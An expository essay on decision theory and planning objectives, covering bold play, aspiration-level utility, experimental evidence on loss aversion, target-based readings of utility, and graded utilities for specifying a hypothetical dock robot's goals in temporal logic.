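Dubins and Savage proved more generally that in an unfavourable game, no strategy has a higher chance of success than bold play, whatever the starting fortune. Bold play means staking the whole fortune or the amount still needed, whichever is smaller. Siegrist's proof starts by considering a gambler who makes one different bet and then plays boldly. Let F(x) be the chance of success from fortune x under bold play. For a gambler at 8, a first bet of one unit lowers the chance from 0.45 to about 0.431, and a first bet of 4 units lowers it to about 0.425. If no such departure helps at any fortune, then under any strategy the average value of F at the gambler's current fortune can't rise from one bet to the next. When play ends, F is 1 at the target and 0 at ruin, so its average equals the strategy's chance of success, which therefore can't exceed the value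 of F at the start. Siegrist checks the single departures for fortunes that are binary fractions of the target, then extends the result to the rest by continuity.

Bold play is not the only optimal strategy. A gambler with 6 units has about a 31% chance whether they stake all 6 or stake 2 to aim for 8 first. A step utility also does not always favour large bets. If each bet won with probability 0.55, unit bets would take the gambler from 8 to 16 with probability 0.83, against 0.55 for the all-in bet, because a long series of small bets lets the advantage accumulate. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2004) shows that if a casino caps each stake at a fixed fraction of the target, and that fraction is an irrational number below one half, then betting as much as the rules allow is not optimal, however unfavourable the game.

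A planner with a target behaves similarly. Xu and Mannor's *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* gives a small MDP as an example. The system first gains or loses 1 with equal chance. The planner then chooses between a safe action, which changes nothing, and a risky one, which gains 1 or loses 2 with equal chance. The goal is to finish with a total of at least 0. Always playing safe succeeds half the time, and so does always taking the risk. Playing safe after a gain and taking the risk after a loss succeeds with probability 0.75. This policy maximizes the chance of meeting the target, but its average total is −0.25, compared with 0 for always playing safe.

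The same thing can happen to the dock robot. Suppose it is behind schedule and has two options. If it takes a detour, it will certainly reach the dock one minute late. If it takes a crowded corridor, it has a 0.1 probability of arriving on time without a collision, and otherwise it hits someone. Maximising P(φ) sends it into the corridor, because the corridor satisfies φ with probability 0.1 and the detour with probability 0.

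Once a violation is certain, every action scores the same. If the deadline has passed, the best achievable probability x(s) is 0 in every state the robot can still reach, so driving into people scores no worse than any other action. The same holds after the first collision, when avoiding a second one no longer raises the score. The robot's next action then depends on how the software breaks ties, whereas a human operator who had missed a deadline would normally still avoid hurting anyone.

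### Aspiration levels

Economists call a cut-off of this kind an aspiration level, meaning a payoff that a person treats as the line between success and failure. Most of their models keep some concern for the amount as well. Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration level, probability of success and failure, and expected utility*, value a lottery X by

V(X) = Σ pᵢ v(xᵢ) + μ⁺ P(success) − μ⁻ P(failure),

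where pᵢ is the probability of payoff xᵢ, v is an ordinary utility function, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are weights of zero or more on the overall chances of ending above and below the aspiration level. They show that this is equivalent to expected utility with a discontinuous utility function. To see why, add μ⁺ to v(x) for every success and subtract μ⁻ for every failure. The average of the new function is V(X), and the function jumps by μ⁺ + μ⁻ at the aspiration level. Maximising a satisfaction probability is the special case in which v is constant, so that only the jump remains.

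A jump in utility is consistent with the continuity axiom. Alaoui and Penta (2022) point out in *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure* that the vNM axioms do not require a utility function over money to be continuous or concave. The continuity axiom concerns mixtures of outcomes, and does not imply that a payoff of £99.99 is nearly as good as £100. Ruling out jumps requires the further assumption that a slight change in a payoff never makes more than a slight difference to its value. An aspiration-level model can keep that assumption everywhere except at the aspiration level.

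Even a small jump in utility at the target can justify an all-in bet. Suppose a gambler with 8 units values money at face value, and reaching 16 brings a bonus worth 2 more units. The all-in bet is then worth 7.2 + 0.45 × 2 = 8.1, slightly more than the 8 units in hand. A gambler who values only reaching the target makes the same bet, so the bet doesn't reveal which kind of gambler someone is. Their choices can differ when success is less likely. With only 4 units, bold play succeeds with probability 0.2025 and is worth about 3.65 to the gambler with the bonus, who does better to keep the money, while the gambler who values only the target still plays.

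Alaoui and Penta keep all the vNM axioms and define attitudes to success and failure by where a person's risk attitude reverses. When a gamble is between a payoff just short of the threshold and one just beyond it, many people seem to prefer the gamble to receiving its average payoff for certain if success is unlikely, and to prefer the average if success is likely. Alaoui and Penta distinguish two sources of this pattern. A person with "failure avoidance" will gamble to escape any given failure, even if the possible success is tiny. A person with "success attachment" will decline the gamble to secure any given success, even if the possible failure is tiny. A person can have both attitudes only if their utility function jumps at the threshold. If the function is continuous, failure avoidance requires it to be steeper just below the threshold, while success attachment requires it to be steeper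 just above.

A pure step shows both patterns, but it doesn't fit their framework, which assumes that more money is always strictly better. Adding even a slight upward slope to the step makes it fit.

A reversal in risk attitude does not prove that utility jumps. Alaoui and Penta's *Attitudes Toward Success and Failure* (2026) gives an example with a continuous utility, −ln(1 − x) for payoffs x below 0 and x/2 from 0 upwards. A gamble with a 3/4 chance of gaining 1 and a 1/4 chance of losing 1 has an expected utility of 0.202, while a sure 0.5, the gamble's average, has a utility of 0.25, so a person with this utility declines the gamble. With the chances swapped, the gamble has an expected utility of −0.395 and a sure loss of 0.5 has a utility of −0.405, so the person accepts it. A curve of this shape comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose,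 in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh losses more heavily. An experiment testing for a jump therefore has to separate the effect of crossing the line from the effect of a bend in the curve.

### Do people's choices show a jump?

Many researchers place the aspiration level at zero, the line between winning and losing money. Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015), in *No aspiration to win?*, tested that assumption in two experiments designed to exploit the jump in utility at the aspiration level. They varied the number of outcomes in the lotteries and used both round and awkward probabilities, in case people fall back on a simple win-or-lose rule when a problem is complicated. They found no support for an aspiration level at zero in either simple or complex lotteries. The aggregate results fit prospect theory, but they also fit a population of people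 with different aspiration levels, since pooling everyone's answers would blur their separate jumps into a smooth curve.

Earlier evidence pointed the other way. Payne (2005), in *It is Whether You Win or Lose*, gave 375 people a gamble with five equally likely results: gains of $100 and $50, nothing, and losses of $25 and $50. They could improve it by adding money to one result or another. Adding a small amount to the zero result raises the chance of a gain from 40% to 60%, while adding the same amount to the $100 prize leaves the chances of winning and losing unchanged. Respondents reacted most to improvements that raised the overall chance of a gain or lowered the overall chance of a loss. In a further study, 151 people again favoured a lower chance of losing, even when it reduced the average payoff.

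Zeisberger (2022), in *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, used simpler lotteries and added controls. He asked 141 students to choose between two lotteries, each with four equally likely results in euros:

- LOW: −45, +0.50, +1 and +52
- HIGH: −40, −1, −0.50 and +56

HIGH has the higher average, 3.63 against 2.13, and the lower variance, but it loses money 75% of the time, while LOW loses money only 25% of the time. Most participants (68.8%) chose LOW. Zeisberger then shifted the middle results so that both lotteries had the same chance of losing. LOW's share fell to 41.8% when both lost 75% of the time, and to 51.1% when both lost 25% of the time.

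The controls make it hard to explain the result by a general dislike of HIGH. LOW gives up €1.50 on average to raise the chance of finishing ahead by 50 percentage points, so someone who otherwise values money at face value would choose it only if the jump at zero were worth more than €3. Someone who cared only about finishing ahead would always choose LOW, yet nearly a third of the students chose HIGH. The choices fit a jump combined with concern for the amounts much better than they fit a pure step for everyone. They can't show whether μ⁻ is larger than μ⁺, as Zeisberger hypothesizes. None of his lotteries has a result of exactly zero, so the chances of success and failure add up to 1, and only the sum μ⁺ + μ⁻ then affects which lottery is better in the formula.

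In another of his experiments, 74 students decided in each of 25 periods how much of their money to put into a single lottery, which was a version of LOW for some and of HIGH for the others. Over the last ten periods, those with LOW invested 67.8% on average and those with HIGH 38.5%. But over all 25 periods HIGH stochastically dominates LOW, so a step utility on final wealth can't justify the preference for LOW, wherever the cut-off lies. A cut-off applied separately in each period could explain it, and so could error. A week later, the participants estimated what full investment would have returned from a starting sum of 20 Swiss francs. Their median estimates were 24.5 francs for LOW and 23 for HIGH, while the correct averages were 22 and 29.9.

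The conflicting studies used different tasks. Zeisberger notes that Diecidue and colleagues asked for certainty equivalents, the sure sums that participants considered exactly as good as a lottery, whereas his own participants chose between two lotteries. Someone whose utility jumps at zero should show the effect in both tasks. When asked for certainty equivalents, this person would name exactly zero for a range of lotteries, because even a tiny sure loss falls below the jump. If the effect appears only when people compare lotteries directly, it may come from a shortcut for comparing them, such as counting losing results, rather than from a stable utility function.

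Aspiration levels also seem to shift. In *Aspirations as reference points*, 172 people stated a personal aspiration level and then made six risky decisions. At first their main reference point was the stated aspiration, but in later decisions it was their starting wealth. Outside the laboratory, *An aspirational perspective on the negative risk-return relationship* (Bakó and Neszveda, 2024) cites marathon runners who aim for a particular time and seem to care little by how much they miss it, and company earnings, whose distribution breaks sharply at the level companies aim for. The paper's own model of investors subtracts a fixed amount of utility for any payoff below the aspiration level but keeps an ordinary risk-averse utility on both sides of it.

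These studies describe how people choose, so they can't show whether a step utility is reasonable. But they are relevant to what an engineer can infer from a client's words. A client who names a deadline has probably identified a point where utility changes sharply. Naming a deadline is only weak evidence that nothing else about the arrival time matters to them. The point may also differ between clients and shift during a task.

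### The defence of the step

Defenders of the pass/fail objective can reply that gambling below the cut-off is a fault only if the person the system serves cares about the underlying quantity, and in that case the formula was the wrong one.

In *On Optimality of Bold Play for Primitive Casinos*, Chen, Shepp and colleagues (2005) imagine a Mr G, who has $20,000 and owes $100,000 to a loan shark who will kill him unless he pays in full. They give him a utility of 0 for any fortune short of the debt and 1 from there on. Suppose the shark's casino offers even-money bets that win with probability 0.45, and the debt doesn't grow. Bold play, which means betting everything he has or just enough to reach $100,000 if that is less, saves Mr G about 15% of the time. Betting $1,000 at a time saves him about once in ten million attempts. Bold play loses money on average, but it would be odd to call it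 reckless for that reason, since money below $100,000 is no use to him.

Xu and Mannor give a more ordinary example. A traveller driving to the airport to catch a plane that leaves soon cares less about the expected driving time than about arriving in time. Few people would object if the traveller took a risky shortcut because the reliable road was sure to be too slow. If the traveller doesn't know exactly when the gate closes, utility falls gradually with arrival time instead of dropping at a single moment, but the reasoning is the same.

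The reply succeeds for Mr G and the traveller because their stakes really are all-or-nothing, but for injuries, accepting that the formula was wrong concedes the objection. Almost everyone thinks a hundred injuries worse than one, so "no injuries ever" does not adequately state what they want, and a planner that maximises its probability will sometimes choose badly. No other single formula would solve the problem. Given "at most ten injuries", the planner would treat ten certain injuries as no worse than none, and would prefer an even chance of none or a hundred to eleven for certain. Any other cut-off has the same defect, because a single formula, however elaborate, divides runs into only two classes. Someone who ranks no injuries above one, and one above a hundred, needs a graded utility.

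To find out which case applies, the designer can ask the client whether it would matter what the robot did after missing the deadline, or whether a second injury would matter after the first. Mr G can honestly answer that nothing after a missed payment matters to him. A hospital that runs a delivery robot can't say the same, and if it maximises P(φ) anyway, the robot's behaviour after a failure will depend on preferences the hospital doesn't have.

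## Reading any utility as the chance of meeting an uncertain target

The traveller who doesn't know when the gate closes cares only about catching the plane, yet their utility falls gradually the later they arrive. A defender of pass/fail scoring can generalise from this case, and the generalisation is almost right mathematically. Perhaps everyone with a graded utility wants to pass some all-or-nothing test and is unsure where the line falls. If so, a probability of success could represent any preferences that expected utility can, and the trouble with "no injuries ever" would come from being too sure where that line is.

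### From a utility to a target

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, proved the basic result for lotteries over money. They assumed a continuous vNM utility U for amounts between a worst and a best, with more money never worse.

1. Rescale U so that the worst amount has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. This leaves the preferences unchanged.
2. A function that rises from 0 to 1 in this way is the cumulative distribution function of some random amount T, which means that U(x) = P(T ≤ x). Call T the target. The utility of x is then the probability that x meets the target.
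3. Let X be the prize from a lottery, and let T be independent of X. Then

E[U(X)] = Σ U(x) · P(X = x) = Σ P(T ≤ x) · P(X = x) = P(T ≤ X).

The lottery's expected utility is therefore the probability that its prize meets the target.

For the earlier agent, whose utility is the square root of money, the rescaled utility of a prize of £x between £0 and £100 is √x/10, so the target has an even chance of being below £25. A sure £50 meets it with probability 0.71, and a coin toss for £100 or nothing meets it with probability 0.5. The agent declines the toss, as before, but now because a modest sum is probably enough. A person is risk-averse if low targets are more likely than high ones, and risk-neutral if the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, explain the S-shaped utility curve of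 prospect theory by a target that is most likely to be near what the person already has.

They also extended the result to Leonard Savage's version of expected utility, in which the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. They concluded that nobody can tell whether an agent who obeys Savage's axioms is maximising expected utility or the chance of meeting a target. An outcome's utility, scaled from 0 to 1, equals the chance of the best outcome in a lottery between the best and worst outcomes that the agent finds equally good. Meeting the target is an event with this probability.

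The outcomes can be runs instead of amounts of money. We scale the utility to lie between 0 and 1, draw a number uniformly at random from that interval, and count a run as passing if its utility is at least that number. A run with utility 0.3 then passes with probability 0.3, and a policy's chance of passing is its expected utility. This works for any bounded utility that has an expected value. It fails, for example, if each extra injury is equally bad and the number of injuries has no limit, because that utility can't be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

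One reason to be suspicious of this construction is that it easily produces a target even when nobody has one in mind. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggested three things that T might stand for: what the person could get by declining the whole choice, a threshold that the person knows only imperfectly, or a prize that someone in their position could fairly expect. They found none of these completely convincing.

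### Targets that depend on the outcome

The third step multiplies two probabilities, which is valid only if the target is independent of the outcome. Suppose a courier brings supplies to a surgeon. The roads are congested on half of all days. On those days the surgeon, who also travels by road, needs the supplies within 30 minutes instead of 10. A van takes 10 minutes on clear days and 30 on congested ones. A train, which runs more often when the roads are congested, takes 30 minutes on clear days and 10 on congested ones. Both have an even chance of taking 10 or 30 minutes, so any utility that depends only on arrival time ranks them equally. But the van always meets the deadline, while the train misses it on every clear day.

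Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor whose target for the return on shares depends on inflation. If H is high inflation and L is low inflation, the chance of success is

P(X ≥ T) = P(X ≥ T_H | H) · P(H) + P(X ≥ T_L | L) · P(L).

To express this as an expected utility, the investor needs a function of both the return and the state of the economy. If inflation is the only link between returns and target, measuring both in real terms removes the problem.

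Temporal logic offers a similar remedy. A run records states as well as arrival times, so a model with the proposition *congested* distinguishes the van's runs from the train's. A single formula can then express the surgeon's requirement:

(*congested* → F≤30 *delivered*) ∧ (¬*congested* → F≤10 *delivered*).

More generally, a utility over runs can represent an uncertain target if the chance that a given run meets the target does not depend on the policy.

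This condition fails if the target depends on the lottery, and preferences can then violate independence. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that people may adopt lower targets when they face better lotteries, which would explain the Allais choices. Suppose $5 million always meets the target, and $1 million meets it with probability 0.85 when the lotteries on offer are poor and 0.95 when they are good. In the poor pair, a 10% chance of $5 million meets the target with probability 0.10, compared with 0.0935 for an 11% chance of $1 million. In the good pair, a sure $1 million meets it with probability 0.95, compared with 0.9455 for a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

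### The axioms

Castagnoli and LiCalzi's *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (2006) works out which preferences have a target representation, with and without independence. It considers an investor, Julia, who wants the best chance of covering her needs in retirement. Her returns depend on the economy, and her needs depend partly on her health. Each investment is an "act" that pays some amount in each possible state of the economy.

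Suppose that Julia's preferences among acts are complete, transitive and continuous, and that she always prefers more money in any state that matters to her. The main further axiom is Savage's sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence. If two acts pay the same whenever some event fails to occur, then changing that shared payment never changes which act she prefers. With finitely many states, at least three of which matter, her preferences satisfy these conditions exactly when there is an uncertain target T such that she ranks acts by P(X ≥ T), the probability that an act's payoff X meets the target. The target may depend on the state.

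To make the target independent of the state, Castagnoli and LiCalzi replace the sure-thing principle with a condition called tradeoff consistency. Roughly, if in a boom raising a payment from £10 to £20 is worth as much as raising it from £50 to £70, the same must be true in a recession. The result is ordinary expected utility. Further theorems extend both results to infinitely many states.

When the target may depend on the state, the probabilities in the representation need not be Julia's beliefs. The representation assigns each state a probability equal to its total weight in her choices. If she cared more about money in a recession than in a boom, the representation would assign a recession a higher probability than she does.

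### An uncertain deadline

In the earlier choice between a sure 15-minute journey and one equally likely to take 5 or 25 minutes, the deadline is now 10, 20 or 30 minutes with equal probability, independent of the arrival time.

| Deadline | Probability | Always 15 minutes | 5 or 25 minutes, equal chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1/3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 minutes | 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 30 minutes | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
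| Chance of being on time | | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The preference for risk under the first deadline and the aversion to it under the second cancel when the two deadlines are equally likely. If the deadlines have probabilities p₁₀, p₂₀ and p₃₀, a sure 15-minute arrival meets the deadline with probability p₂₀ + p₃₀ and the gamble does so with probability 1/2 + p₃₀/2. The difference is (p₂₀ − p₁₀)/2, so the sure arrival is better if 20 minutes is a more likely deadline than 10. The probability of the 30-minute deadline does not affect the comparison because both options always meet it.

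Some risk attitude remains. Arriving in exactly 10 minutes is always on time, whereas an even chance of 9 or 11 minutes succeeds with probability 5/6. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first half hour, the small steps disappear, and the utility of arriving after t minutes is 1 − t/30. A person with this utility is risk-neutral about arrival times up to 30 minutes. Arriving at 30 minutes or later has utility 0, so an even chance of 10 or 50 minutes is better than a sure 30.

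Bordley and LiCalzi argue that people usually know their present target better than their future one, so a utility function for later use should be flatter. Suppose the deadline is normally distributed with a mean of 20 minutes. If its standard deviation is 5 minutes, the sure 15 minutes succeeds with probability 0.84 and the gamble with probability 0.58. If its standard deviation is 20 minutes, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.59.

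### Graded utilities as nested formulas

The same idea turns many graded utilities into a set of ordinary specifications. Take a utility u on runs with finitely many values, 0 = v₀ < v₁ < … < vₙ = 1. For each i from 1 to n, suppose that the formula φᵢ is true of exactly those runs whose utility is at least vᵢ. The formulas are nested, since a run that satisfies φᵢ also satisfies every formula before it. A run with utility vₖ satisfies φ₁ to φₖ and no others, so adding up the steps v₁ − v₀, v₂ − v₁ and so on up to vₖ − vₖ₋₁ recovers vₖ. Averaging over runs gives

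E[u] = Σ (vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁) · P(φᵢ).

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. The designer ranks policies the same way as someone who cares only about meeting the real requirement, but is unsure which φᵢ that is and gives each one a probability equal to its weight.

Earlier, Careful came to rank above Fast when the utilities were 1 for docking on time, 0.3 for arriving late, 0.05 for never moving and 0 for hitting someone. Three formulas with weights 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70 reproduce those utilities.

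| Policy | P(G ¬*hit*) | P(F *dock* ∧ G ¬*hit*) | P(F≤10 *dock* ∧ G ¬*hit*) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Careful | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.965 |
| Parked | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The decomposition works only if the logic can express each level of the utility. LTL, for example, cannot express "the robot is on its charger at every even-numbered step", although a simple automaton can check it. *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments* (Almagor and Kupferman, 2016) cites a theorem that guarantees suitable automata for one family of logics with graded truth values. A formula of length n has at most 2ⁿ possible values, and for any set of those values, some automaton accepts exactly the runs whose value is in the set.

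A bounded utility with infinitely many values, such as one that falls steadily with energy use, needs an approximation. Rounding it down to the nearest hundredth lowers any policy's expected utility by at most 0.01 and leaves at most a hundred levels to express.

### Planning with a belief about formulas

When a robot learns a task from demonstrations, the correct formula may be uncertain. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, use the example of setting a dinner table. If the teacher puts the dishes down before the cutlery, the order may be a social convention or a coincidence. They therefore represent the task by a probability distribution over LTL formulas and compare four ways to score a run.

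The "minimum regret" score adds the probability of each formula that the run satisfies and subtracts the probability of each formula that it violates. A run that satisfies the true formula with probability p scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so maximising the average score maximises the chance of satisfying the true formula. Shah and colleagues show how to combine the automata for the separate formulas into one, so that a standard planning algorithm can find the policy with the highest average score. A planner could not maximise the probability of satisfying each formula separately, because different formulas may favour different policies.

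Another criterion uses only the most likely formula, which saves computation but can give a worse answer. Suppose the deadline is 10 minutes with probability 0.4, and 20 or 30 minutes with probability 0.3 each. One route always takes 15 minutes, and another has an even chance of taking 5 minutes or never arriving. This criterion picks the second route, because it meets the 10-minute deadline with probability 0.5 and the first route never does. But the first route has a 0.6 chance of meeting the true deadline, and the second has only a 0.5 chance. A third criterion, "chance constrained", drops only the least likely formulas, keeping their total probability within a chosen limit.

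The fourth, "maximum coverage", counts the formulas that a run satisfies, and Shah and colleagues recommend it when the formulas come from different experts. Whether that is sensible depends on why the experts differ, a distinction Bordley and LiCalzi draw for groups in general. If the experts disagree about what one client wants, they have different beliefs about a common target, and averaging those beliefs is reasonable. If they want different things themselves, averaging is a compromise between interests, and the group might prefer the policy most likely to meet everyone's target. When the targets are independent, that probability is the product of the individual utilities. An option that gives two people utilities of 1 and 0.1 has a higher average than one that gives each 0.5, but a lower product.

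Choices alone don't reveal which formulas a designer is unsure about. A designer who thinks α and β equally likely to be the requirement assigns utility 1 to a run that satisfies both, 0.5 to a run that satisfies exactly one, and 0 to a run that satisfies neither. A designer who thinks α ∨ β and α ∧ β equally likely assigns each run the same utility as the first designer does.

### Separate targets for separate attributes

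A natural approach is often to set a separate target for each attribute of an outcome, such as cost, delay and damage. The simplest version counts an outcome as a success only if it meets every target, and it cannot represent every utility. Suppose a building sends an alarm by radio and by cable. The utility is 0 if neither signal arrives, 0.8 if one arrives and 1 if both arrive. Radio alone would have to meet both targets with probability 0.8, so the cable target would be met without a cable signal with probability at least 0.8. By the same argument, the radio target would be met without a radio signal with probability at least 0.8. Both targets would then be met without any signal with probability at least 0.6, but the utility of no signal is 0.

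Tsetlin and Winkler (2006), in *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*, showed that this failure is general and that a looser definition doesn't fully repair it. That definition, from Bordley and Kirkwood (2004), *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets*, makes utility depend only on which targets an outcome meets. It covers cases that resemble a machine whose parts must all work, and others, such as the alarm, that resemble a machine with a backup. All such preferences are equivalent to ordinary multiattribute utilities. Tsetlin and Winkler found that some multiattribute utilities have no equivalent target-based form, though those in certain well-known classes do.

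For two attributes, Fantozzi, in *The Target-Based Utility Model*, gives Tsetlin and Winkler's formula as

u(x, y) = u₁F₁(x) + u₂F₂(y) + (1 − u₁ − u₂)F₁₂(x, y).

Here F₁ and F₂ are the probabilities of meeting each target, F₁₂ is the probability of meeting both, and u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of meeting only the first or only the second. Only the last term lets one attribute affect the value of improving the other. Its coefficient always has the same sign, so the attributes can't reinforce each other at some levels and partly replace each other at others.

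In real preferences, two attributes can reinforce each other at low levels and partly replace each other at high levels. Suppose two suppliers each deliver up to two units of blood, and the hospital's utilities for a total of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units are 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. If the hospital has no blood, one unit from either supplier adds 0.1 but one from each adds 0.6, so the units reinforce each other. If it already has one unit from each, another from either supplier adds 0.3 but another from both adds only 0.4, so the units partly replace each other. No pair of separate targets, one for each supplier, can produce this pattern. A single target for the total can, if the hospital needs 1, 2, 3 or 4 units with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The limit therefore applies to setting a separate target for each attribute, and a formula about the whole run can avoid it.

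### Whether there is a target to find

In *Utility–Probability Duality*, Abbas and Matheson use the same mathematics but decline to treat a utility as a belief about a target, preferring to keep beliefs about what will happen separate from preferences over the results. The difference matters when someone can find out what the target is. In the example with three equally likely deadlines, suppose the operator can phone ahead and ask which one applies. The robot can then take the gamble if the deadline is 10 minutes and the sure route if it is 20, which raises the chance of success from 2/3 to 5/6. If the operator's utility falls with delay only because waiting is unpleasant, there is no deadline to ask about. The equivalence between the two readings doesn't cover the case where the operator can ask, because acting on the answer makes the arrival time depend on the deadline.

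An uncertain target seems artificial for injuries. If the requirement is "at most N injuries", with N equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, one certain injury scores 0.99 and an even chance of none or a hundred scores 0.5. This avoids the bad choice that "no injuries ever" produced. But people who make the better choice do so because they think more injuries are worse, not because they are unsure whether the rules permit 40.

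The target version also needs as many numbers as the utility version. Once the worst and best utilities are set to 0 and 1, a utility with n + 1 levels has n − 1 values left to choose, and n weights that add up to 1 also leave n − 1 free choices. Bordley and LiCalzi argue that the target version's numbers are easier to supply because people need only judge probabilities. In *Elicitation in Target-Oriented Utility* (2018), Bordley adds that a benchmark is often easy to identify when it rests on the status quo or on a particularly good or bad outcome, and that data can then describe its uncertainty. This is an advantage for an airport gate or a customer's delivery window, where there are records to consult. Without records, judging how likely it is that three injuries would be acceptable is no easier than judging what risk of a hundred injuries one would accept to avoid three.

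A fixed target, even a well-chosen one, cannot generally replace an uncertain one. Abbas and Matheson define the "aspiration equivalent" of a lottery as the fixed target that the lottery meets with a probability equal to its expected utility. In their example, a risk-averse executive faces a profit between $0 and $200 that averages $100. The expected utility is about 0.90 and the aspiration equivalent is about $44. A different lottery has a different aspiration equivalent, and calculating it requires the utility function that the fixed target was supposed to replace. Abbas and Matheson warn that managers who aim for a fixed target often make choices that don't maximise the executive's expected utility.

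Maximising P(φ) for a single formula amounts to being certain that φ is the requirement. Suppose the dock robot's client is sure that collisions are unacceptable but assigns probability q to the real deadline being later than 10 minutes. Careful, which is never more than a minute late, then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05q, while Fast stays at 0.96. Fast is better only if the client is more than 80% sure of the 10-minute deadline.

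## Giving outcomes degrees

A client who is certain about the 10-minute deadline may still think a collision is far worse than a minute's delay. Expected utility can represent that preference directly, because the vNM axioms don't limit a utility function to two values. For example, the client might assign 1 to docking on time, 0.8 to docking a minute late, 0 to staying parked and −20 to hitting someone.

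| Policy | On time (1) | One minute late (0.8) | Never moves (0) | Hits someone (−20) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Fast | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A policy that always docked on time would score 1. The risk of lateness lowers Careful's score by 0.01, to 0.99, and the risk of a collision lowers Fast's by 0.84, to 0.16. If a collision has utility c, Fast scores 0.96 + 0.04c, which exceeds Careful's 0.99 only if c is above 0.75. So a client with these views on lateness agrees with the ranking by P(φ) only if they rate hitting someone almost as highly as arriving a minute late.

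Graded utilities also matter once the robot can no longer satisfy φ. When the robot is behind schedule, the detour that arrives a minute late scores 0.8, while the crowded corridor, with a 0.9 chance of a collision, scores −17.9. After the robot has docked late, hitting someone still lowers the score by 20.8.

The figure of −20 means the client is indifferent between leaving the robot parked and a lottery with a 20/21 chance of docking on time and a 1/21 chance of hitting someone. Many people would call that collision risk of nearly 5% reckless, so −20 may be too mild. Fast scores the same as Parked at −24 and worse below that, but Careful stays first in both cases.

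### Goals with deadlines, shortfalls and costs

Nobody can assign a utility to every possible run one at a time. Haddawy and Hanks, who showed that only a two-valued utility always agrees with the probability of success, proposed building a richer one out of goals. They had in mind instructions such as fetching three library books, or two if somebody has borrowed the third, and running errands without wasting expensive fuel. In the simplest version of their model, a run c has utility

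U(c) = k₁U₁(c) + … + kₙUₙ(c) + kᵣUᵣ(c).

Each Uᵢ measures how far the run achieves goal i, Uᵣ measures how sparingly it uses resources, and the weights k determine how much of one of these the client would give up for more of another. A run can partly achieve a goal. If the goal is to have a block on top of a red block by noon, a run that puts it on a block of another colour might score 0.7, and a run that leaves it on the table might score 0.

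Lateness can lower an outcome's value gradually. In one of their examples, a truck delivers tomatoes during a 40-minute window. The client's answers imply, after rescaling, that a ton delivered in the first minute is worth 40 points, a ton in the second 39, and so on down to 1. One plan has an even chance of delivering both tons in the first minute or one ton in each of the first two minutes, and averages 79.5 points. Another has a 60% chance of delivering both tons in the second minute and a 40% chance of delivering both in the first, and averages 78.8. Both plans are certain to meet the requirement "two tons within two minutes", so the probability of meeting it does not distinguish them.

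Adding up the goals' utilities assumes that the value of achieving one goal does not depend on the others. This assumption fails for a truck that must be both loaded and fuelled by 7 a.m., because neither loading nor fuelling is useful without the other. Haddawy and Hanks treat such a pair as a single goal with two parts. They also have a version that multiplies the Uᵢ, which requires a weaker kind of independence. The structure of these utilities lets their planner, DRIPS, avoid evaluating every plan. It groups similar plans and discards a group when its best possible score is below another group's worst. DRIPS evaluated only 12 of the 41 plans in a version of the tomato problem and discarded 89% of the more than 6,000 plans in a medical problem.

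### A bonus for reaching the goal

When there is one goal and one cost, the designer has to decide how much extra cost a slightly better chance of success justifies. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) describes someone who wants to cross a river that flows to a waterfall. Swimming is risky, but less so further upstream. A bridge 10,000 metres away is completely safe. A planner that maximises the chance of success first, and uses cost only to break ties, always walks to the bridge, however small the risk of swimming from 9,999 metres.

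Their criterion, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), gives a run with total cost C the utility

U = u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it does not.

The function u strictly decreases as cost rises and stays between Umin and Umax, and K is a constant bonus. A policy's score is the expected value of U, so GUBS is an expected-utility criterion and satisfies the vNM axioms.

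If K is greater than Umax − Umin, every run that reaches the goal ranks above every run that does not, because every success scores more than Umin + (Umax − Umin) = Umax and no failure scores more than Umax. The limits on u are essential because, if each extra unit of cost always lowered the score by the same amount, a success with a high enough cost would rank below a low-cost failure, whatever the bonus.

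This condition ranks runs, but a policy with a lower chance of success can still score higher. Suppose u lies between 0 and 1 and K is 1.1. Certain success at an enormous cost scores about 1.1, while a 60% chance of success at almost no cost scores about 0.6 × 2.1 = 1.26.

Freire and Delgado also work out how much probability of reaching the goal a policy can give up. Let one policy reach the goal with probability P and another with a lower probability P′.

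1. The first policy scores at least Umin + K·P, because its cost utility is never below Umin.
2. The second scores at most P′·Umax + (1 − P′)·Umin + K·P′. It reaches this limit if its successes cost nothing. Its failures have utility Umin because every action has a cost, and a run that never reaches the goal goes on paying forever.
3. The second policy can win only if its upper limit exceeds the first policy's lower limit, which simplifies to

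P′/P > K / (Umax − Umin + K).

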